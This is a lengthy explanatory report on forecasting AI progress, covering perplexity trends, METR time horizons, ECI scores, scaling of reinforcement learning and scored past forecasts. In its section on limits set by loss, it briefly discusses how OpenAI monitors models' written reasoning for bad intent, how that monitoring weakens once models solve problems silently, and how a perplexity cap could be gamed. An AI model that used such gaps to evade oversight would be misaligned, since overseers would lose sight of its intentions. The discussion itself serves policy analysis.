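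Ideas from AI probably did not start the acceleration, because more than four fifths of the fall between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had already happened by GPT-6 Astra. AI could still have helped earlier by writing code and running experiments, letting people test their own ideas faster.

A second explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while research results and computing power accumulated. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then trained several larger models in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for another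 of OpenAI's largest training runs, since outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest runs take three or four months.

gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". It fits the table well, because the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It also differs from the first explanation in what it implies for 2027. A backlog runs out, so the fall should slow down once OpenAI has used it up. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the fall could continue or get steeper.

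Toby Ord instead suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and critics worry that the chart may not correct for this. For example, if a model's errors over a file of 1,000 tokens add up to 900, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If a better model's errors add up to only 870, but it divides the same file into 950 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.92, so it seems worse.

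An uncorrected change in OpenAI's tokens could hide progress around 2024, making the early part of the curve look too flat. It could not produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

Ord's other objection is that newer models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 openly downloadable models on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, using only text from after the models' training data ended, and the three sets of losses correlated strongly. This makes it less likely that measuring loss on code is misleading, but the 19 did not include OpenAI's models, whose training may have shifted towards code more sharply.

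Anthropic's record is a partial check on all three explanations. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test text, so their values can't be compared directly.

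Only one of the two companies had a flat period, which supports the idea that OpenAI was catching up. But neither catching up at OpenAI nor a flaw in its sample can explain a speed-up at Anthropic. If that speed-up is real, something else, possibly help from AI, probably contributed at both companies. The evidence for it is weak, though, so most of OpenAI's acceleration may still have been a one-off.

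### Why test scores did not speed up with it

METR found no break in early 2026 in two indices that each combine many tests into one score, its own METR Capability Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. If loss were a good gauge of ability, test scores should have started rising faster then as well.

An earlier mismatch was in the opposite direction. The ECI began rising faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that this acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's own models.

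In a research note of 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation for the missing break. They think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a large number of output tokens. Log-perplexity measures only how well they predict text. Scores on the two indices depend on both abilities, because the indices let models write as much as they need.

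Reinforcement learning could help a model solve more problems without changing the loss of the pretrained model it started from. Suppose, as an invented example, that a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. If it never checks its work, it solves the problem 36% of the time. If reinforcement learning teaches it to reread its steps and correct half of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 97.5% and it solves the problem 60% of the time.

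METR hypothesizes that progress in OpenAI's models came mostly from better use of output tokens from 2024 to 2025, and more from better prediction in 2026, with the indices rising at a similar rate throughout. The hypothesis appears in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

The first half of the hypothesis is well supported, but the second half is more speculative because it requires gains from using more tokens to have slowed at about the time the loss began to fall faster. Researchers could test it by giving old and new models problems that they must answer without writing out any reasoning. If the second half is right, scores should have risen faster in 2026. OpenAI's research from November found that models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without written reasoning, which is a hint of this.

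### GPT-4o and o3

Jared Kaplan, who led the early work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to relying on it alone, because it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on measures such as the ECI but barely changed the loss.

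Two of OpenAI's models have nearly the same loss but very different scores on the ECI. GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a log-perplexity of 0.904, and the reasoning model o3, from April 2025, has one of 0.902. On average, o3's pretrained model gives the right token only 0.2% more probability than GPT-4o's. Yet GPT-4o scores about 127 on the ECI and o3 about 149. That gap is larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and GPT-5, whose scores Epoch AI fixes at 130 and 150 to set the scale.

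A forecaster in 2024 who knew o3's loss exactly would have expected a model about as capable as GPT-4o. Even a reliable rule for converting loss into scores would have failed here, because it was based on models that had not gone through the same later training. The chart puts o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at the same point as GPT-4o. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking, does not reduce perplexity.

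The step from GPT-4o to o3 may be an extreme case, since a new method was introduced between them. Ivanov used the same 19 downloadable models to estimate how much models improve at a fixed loss in more ordinary circumstances. All were reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula that predicts a model's ECI from its loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores.

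At a fixed loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, with a likely range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their improvement did not require a lower loss. At 6.9 points a year, the ECI would have risen by about 6 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, but it rose by 22.

This is encouraging for forecasts of average ability, because two numbers were enough to estimate a model's overall score fairly well. But one of them, the release date, stands in for every improvement outside pretraining. Forecasting with it means assuming those improvements will continue at the same rate, and a new method like the one behind o1 would break that assumption. An overall score also doesn't show which new abilities contribute to it.

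### Limits set by loss

Pachocki published the record partly to support a proposal. Before anyone uses a model with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, he wants the leading developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, how to look for holes in the arguments that they are safe, and what to disclose. He also wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI.

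He is particularly concerned about monitoring. OpenAI looks for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning that its models write out, and it has less to read when a model can solve a problem without writing anything. One of his suggested milestones is a replacement for this kind of monitoring. He has not proposed a value for the limits or a way to enforce them.

A limit of this kind can be set without knowing which abilities lie beyond it. But as o3 showed, a model can become much more capable without crossing it. If Ivanov's result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Developers might also find ways around it. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, however capable it was otherwise.

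Kaplan says he is eager to work on shared measures, but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for the shortcomings of loss. Developers would also need to measure loss in the same way. If they use different test text, or their models divide it into tokens differently, a loss of 0.70 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.70 at another.

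## How far can trends over time be extended, and how have forecasts turned out?

Most public forecasts of AI plot test results against the date, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with loss. The forecaster draws a line through the best results of past years and extends it. These lines have kept rising since 2019, but several became steeper in 2024, and a change in slope makes a large difference within two years. Most of the forecasts that people later scored had predicted too little progress.

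### What a trend over time combines

Unlike a scaling law, a trend over time relates results to dates. Results improve over time because companies spend more money, use more compute, find better methods and collect better data, and the trend shows only the combined effect of these changes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better methods make each operation four times as effective as the year before. The combined effect is the same as multiplying compute by 16 every year. If the money runs out and compute stops growing, a sixteenfold gain takes two years instead of one, and the trend line becomes half as steep. Before that point, the line would look the same as if compute were going to keep growing. The line can also stay straight while its causes change. If compute growth fell to twofold a year just as progress in methods rose to eightfold,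 the combined gain would still be sixteenfold.

Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do by a given date is therefore different from forecasting what they could do at a given size. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it will reach a thousand times its present level in five years, but a model trained then would also benefit from five years of better methods. Extending a trend by five years is an attempt to predict that model's abilities, while a scaling law predicts how today's methods would perform at a thousand times the scale.

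### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely discussed trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

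METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can check for success. It pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR uses estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable times for them.

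An AI agent, which is a model with tools that works through many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-curve to the results, which can be written as

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and s is a constant that sets how quickly success falls off with length. If s is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has an 80% chance at a 30-minute task, 50% at a two-hour task and 20% at an eight-hour task.

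A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

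The people METR pays are new to each project, so an employee who knows the project would often be faster. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error made every task look twice as long, every model's horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. The rate could change if the error affected long tasks more than short ones, for example because the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled. ErnestScribbler could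 not test for that difference in skill.

The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family's progress could appear to speed up just because its horizon was passing through the 2-to-30-minute range. That can't explain the rapid growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

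### One score from many tests

The other common trend uses the combined scores in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Each model has an unknown ability, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty and steepness. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known benchmark scores.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and the expected score of a model with ability C is 1/(1 + exp(−0.2(C − 145))). A model with an ability of 140 would score 27%, one with 145 would score 50% and one with 150 would score 73%. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took tests in common with both. It also avoids relying on a single benchmark, which stops being informative once models score near 100%.

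The scale has no natural zero, so dividing a score of 160 by a score of 130 doesn't measure how many times as capable one model is as the other. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and even these shift slightly when Epoch AI recalculates the index. The reasoning model o3 scores about 149 in one version and 147 in another. Scores for early models are especially uncertain. GPT-4 has a score of 126 with a likely range of 115 to 133, which is almost as wide as the gap between the 2024 and 2025 models that define the scale.

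A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the whole index but trails it 164 to 167 on software engineering.

### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace already seemed to be increasing. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole period, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

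METR then enlarged its set of tasks and, in January 2026, re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured (METR, 2026). The new values generally fell within the old margins of error. In November, it added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time after that update as 3.6 months, roughly half the figure first published. It describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but that rate fits the newer models better than the full series from 2019.

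Individual models show the same pattern. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). By the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. That is about three doublings from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about ten months earlier.

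### The same start at two speeds

Suppose that the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026. Here is where it would go at the doubling time first reported in 2025 and at the newer one:

| Time from the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 72 hours | 127 hours | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 131 hours | 403 hours | 3.1 |
| 24 months | 431 hours | 4,064 hours | 9.4 |

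After two years, the slower trend reaches tasks that take a person about 11 working weeks, and the faster trend reaches tasks that take about two years. Both would count as straightforward extrapolations of METR's data.

A wrong starting point distorts the forecast less than a wrong doubling time. If the true horizon were about 17 hours instead of 40, every number in the table would be too high by a factor of 2.3, and each milestone on the faster trend would come about four months later than forecast. The error from a wrong doubling time grows the further the trend is extended. After five years, when training compute would be a thousand times larger at fourfold growth a year, the slower trend predicts tasks that take one person nearly eight years, while the faster one predicts tasks that take about 2,000 years, too long for METR to measure by timing people.

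### When the lines became steeper

Epoch AI looked for trend breaks and found that the best score on the ECI rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. A forecast that extended the earlier ECI trend would have predicted only about half of the gain that followed.

A break in a fitted trend can be an accident of the data, so in April 2026 Epoch AI ran a test closer to real forecasting. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results, checked how well each predicted later results, then added one more result to the fit and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

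On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But on each measure, several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well. The test therefore shows that progress sped up, but not how fast it will be in the future, because curves that agree over six months can differ enormously over five years.

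The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The lack of a speed-up may mean little, because the researchers had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. It may also mean that the speed-up on the other three measures doesn't extend to other kinds of tasks. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, subjects that companies have concentrated on and where a program can check the answers during reinforcement learning.

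### One acceleration or several?

These lines follow the best model from any company, but nostalgebraist argues that each laboratory sped up once, at a different time. The ECI scores that Epoch AI published fit this idea fairly well:

| Company | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024: 128 | o1, December 2024: 142 | 14 points in 7 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 134 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 142 | 8 points in 4 months |
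| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro, February 2025: 135 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025: 144 | 9 points in 2 months |

OpenAI's score had risen by less than three points in the 14 months before GPT-4o. All three of the later models reason at length before answering. But each score is uncertain by several points, and anyone free to choose which two models to compare can easily find a jump.

If nostalgebraist is right, a line through the best results of all companies bends whenever another company makes the change, and a forecaster might mistake a few separate events for one acceleration that will continue. The bending would stop once the last company had made the change, and each company would then continue at its new pace until something else changed.

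A total can accelerate when none of its parts do. The revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year all along, and Anthropic tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger share of it. Total revenue could not grow more than tenfold a year for long unless Anthropic's growth sped up.

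### Faster progress at Anthropic

A newer break from the trend appeared at one company, Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research there, using internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, a period that already included most of the reasoning models.

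Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

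Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Public scores show weaker signs of a break. The best ECI score rose from 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is 1.2 points a month, compared with about 1.5 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The two estimates could both be right, since one company's progress can speed up without the best score across all companies rising faster.

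If AI help is the main cause, the trend contains a feedback loop that a straight line leaves out. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how large the effect on researchers would have to be. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, so if only the methods speed up, their pace has to more than double to double the total. In the invented example, each grows fourfold a year, for combined growth of 16-fold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means 256-fold growth a year (16 times 16). With compute still growing fourfold, the methods would have to improve 64-fold, which is three times as fast on the same scale. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times.

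Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so with the same compute, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times the labour. Anthropic's employees informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

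Cotra argues that better models would speed up research further, and that a naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's figure depends on the assumed split between labour and compute, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. But Cotra does identify a cause that could make the line steeper, which most extrapolations do not. The calculation already includes the opposing cause, that new ideas take more and more work, but nobody has measured precisely which of the two will be stronger.

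### Why the newest models are harder to measure

A trend also becomes less useful if nobody can measure its latest points reliably. In March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. By May, METR had marked all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

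One reason is that long tasks are scarce. Suppose a set of tests has ten tasks of about 16 hours, and a model has a 50% chance of solving each. It will solve between three and seven of them about 90% of the time, and on the S-curve with s = 1, success rates of 30% and 70% correspond to task lengths that differ by more than a factor of five. Writing more long tasks is expensive, and so is paying experts to spend a week on each, so METR has to estimate many of the lengths. Once a model solves nearly every task, the length at which its success would fall to 50% is beyond the longest task, and measuring it requires extrapolation.

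METR responded in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that need judgement, as well as longer tasks that let it estimate GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week.

Models did worse on the judgement tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar result at Epoch AI, which gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two models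 at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

Tasks like these are hard to put on a trendline because people have to grade them, graders disagree, and a result of zero useful tests gives no slope to extend. The smooth exponential curve therefore describes the part of the work that is easiest to check, and forecasters have little past data for predicting the rest.

### Can a line warn of its own end?

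In June 2024, before most of the breaks described above, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case against extending trends. They argued in *AI scaling myths* that every such trend eventually ends, and that the trendline can't be used to predict when. Their historical examples were processor clock speeds and aircraft speeds.

Processor clock speed, the number of basic cycles a processor completes per second, rose about 800-fold between 1981 and 2004, from 4.77 million in the first IBM PC to 3.8 billion in Intel's fastest chips. At the same rate of growth, it would have passed a trillion by 2024, but it reached about 6 billion. Passenger aircraft got faster for half a century, until the jets of the late 1950s, which flew about as fast as today's. Concorde later flew at twice the speed of sound, but it was costly and noisy, and airlines stopped flying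 it in 2003.

Two quantities could both start at 1 and almost double every period at first, even if one eventually levels off at 100 and the other at 10,000. After three periods they would be at 7.5 and 8.0, and after ten they would be at 91 and 929. METR's horizon estimates can be wrong by more than a factor of two, so nobody could tell these curves apart after three periods. One reason METR gives for not fitting a curve with a ceiling is that tiny differences in the early data would put the ceiling at very different levels. It extends the exponential instead because it has seen no sign of slowing.

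Abilities have not plateaued so far, though readers of Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected them to. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers were close to running out of high-quality text and saw strong pressure to make models smaller. OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat until 2026, but the ECI and the time horizon began rising faster in that period, mostly because of reasoning training. Predicting flat abilities from the flat loss would therefore have been badly wrong.

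Their narrower claim, about what a line can reveal, has held up better, although the evidence for it came from an acceleration rather than a plateau. Nothing in the ECI line before April 2024 indicated that it was about to get steeper. The claim therefore implies as much uncertainty about sudden accelerations as about sudden plateaus.

Other evidence can show that a trend may soon end, even while the trend itself looks steady. In 2001, chip clock speeds were still climbing, but the chips were also getting hotter. Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that year that, if trends continued, a chip would soon give off as much heat for its area as a nuclear reactor. Engineers who understood the heat problem therefore had reason to doubt that speeds would keep rising. For AI, the equivalent would be to track spending, chips, data and research methods separately, and to ask how long each can keep growing.

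### How the forecasts turned out

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest that was one of the earliest careful tests of such forecasts. Participants predicted scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best model then scored about 7%. Their median forecast for the best MATH score in June 2022 was 12.7%. Google's Minerva had reached 50.3% by then, a level they had not expected until around 2025.

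No simple trendline would have given 50%, because progress on MATH had been slow. Google took its large PaLM model, trained it further on scientific and mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and picked the most common of many answers. Each technique was known or nearly so, but the forecasters did not expect one team to combine them within a year. They overestimated progress on a different test, which measured image recognition under deliberate interference.

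Forecasts of the time horizon have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025 that might have brought the horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

In January 2026, Cotra made the opposite mistake, forecasting too little progress. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of a result below about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of one above about 40. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was halfway to the median, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's working week is at about the upper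 limit of that range, so the forecast was too low but not absurd.

Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026) is the broadest check of forecasts so far, covering 18 months. Todd found that superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and members of the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but still predicted that models would score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. They reached 94% by September.

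| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 contest, MATH in June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | too low |
| Greenblatt, fast scenario for the time horizon by August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours | too high |
| Cotra, time horizon by the end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November | too low |
| Todd, FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | too low |
| Superforecasters, combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | too low |

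Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that things will change about as fast as they have in the past. This works for most political questions but fails when growth is exponential and getting faster. Company leaders came closest, perhaps because they can see unreleased models and know their own spending plans. But they also have a commercial interest in optimism, and the same forecasts would have been badly wrong if progress had slowed.

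The misses are not fully independent, because nearly all the forecasts that Todd scored covered the same period, and one unexpected acceleration would make all of them too low. The misses are good evidence that people underestimated that acceleration, but weaker evidence that forecasts made today are too low, because many forecasters have since adjusted. Cotra's forecast for 2026, for example, already allowed for faster growth.

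The direction of the error also depends on what people were predicting. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from ECI scores gave 80% horizons (the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time) that were 33 times as long as OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google observed. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would mean a lag of about a year and a half if AI improved as fast at real work as on METR's benchmark. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, so the lag would be increasing.

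Naam compares estimates from tidy tests with results from messy jobs, and differences in how people measure the length of a job could explain part of the gap. By Naam's figures, *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, overestimated the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI by a factor of 111. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's finding that AI research at Anthropic was already moving about twice as fast came several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

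## What if the larger system is built and trained differently?

A scaling law predicts a larger model's loss only if the developer builds and trains that model the same way as the smaller ones. Developers usually change their methods from one model to the next, and a good change can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute tenfold or more. Some changes show their full benefit only in large models, so small experiments can be a poor guide to which ones matter.

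The five constants in the Chinchilla formula depend on the design of the network and the quality of the training text, so researchers have to estimate them again when either changes.

It may not be possible to make today's system a thousand times larger without changing anything else. Patel and Han (2026) point out in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that many things tend to break as models and training runs grow. For example, the chips run out of memory, or the adjustments to the parameters grow out of control. They think much research on network design has been valuable mainly because it removed such obstacles and made larger amounts of compute usable.

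### Reinforcement learning levels off

Scaling laws for loss cover pretraining and leave out reinforcement learning, which has been growing quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for it in o3 as in o1, as Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each of which is an hour of work by one AI chip, to find out whether its results can be predicted too. The results followed an S-curve:

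R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)ᵇ)

R is the share of problems that a model solves after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the share it solved before that training. A is the ceiling that R approaches, M is the number of GPU-hours needed to reach half of the possible gain, and b sets how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run in which an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to solve mathematics problems. The curve closely predicted the model's results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A second forecast, for a larger model, extended from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Both forecasts were good, but they extended to only two and almost three times the compute used to fit them.

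The ceiling depends on the recipe. When the team carried out the last step of the network's calculation with more precise numbers, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also found that a method that leads at small scale can fall behind at large scale. Here are two invented recipes that both start from 20%, with b = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 61% and gets halfway after 5,000:

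| GPU-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 59% |
| 10,000,000 | 50% | 61% |

A developer who compared scores after 1,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues recommend fitting the curve and comparing the estimated ceilings instead. This method still takes a fair amount of compute, because they got stable fits only when they left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and some recipes became unstable after about 4,000.

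With the second recipe, a thousandfold increase from 10,000 GPU-hours adds 14 points, and 12 of them come from the first factor of ten. So a developer who scaled up only reinforcement learning would soon gain very little. But the formula describes one model training on one set of problems, and a better model can gain more from the same training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the larger model in Khatri and colleagues' experiments matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. To forecast a system with both more pretraining and more reinforcement learning, a developer would need to know how the ceiling changes as the pretrained model improves, and two models are not enough to fit that curve.

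Anthropic's models show the same pattern as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, whose scores differed far more than their losses. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心.

### Compute spent on the answer

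A developer can also use more compute each time a model answers, by using a larger model, letting it reason for longer or having it try several times. This extra compute is needed for every question, whereas the model is trained only once.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested how model size affects reasoning by giving puzzles of adjustable length to five models from the company DeepSeek, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In one puzzle, the model had to add up a list of n numbers between 0 and 100. The chance of a correct sum fell roughly as exp(−n/v), where v was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the smallest model would add up a list of 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time, and the largest about 76%.

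Doubling the parameters multiplied v by about 1.61. Chinchilla scaling gives a model 32 times the parameters for a thousand times the compute. If the pattern continued, that model could handle lists about 11 times as long, with a likely range of 6 to 19 times. Each token would take 32 times the compute, and the larger models did not need fewer tokens to solve a puzzle. A short ordinary program can solve these puzzles, and all five models belong to one family, so the exponent may well be different for useful work.

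*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of this research, finds no fixed increase in parameters that matches the effect of using ten times the compute per answer. In some tests of mathematical reasoning, small models that made many attempts beat larger models using the same total compute, but the results depended on the tasks, the models and the method for choosing among the attempts.

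More attempts can even lower a score. Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions, and a model answers each one several times and submits its most common answer. On half the questions each attempt is right 80% of the time, and on the other half 45%. With one attempt per question, the model scores 62.5%. With three it scores 66%. With a very large number of attempts, it gets every question in the first half right and every question in the second half wrong, and scores 50%.

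The past results that forecasters extrapolate from also depend on how much compute models were allowed to use when answering. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the usual caps on AI agents' compute changed which tasks they could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A forecast of a test score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much compute the model may use on the test.

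### Better text

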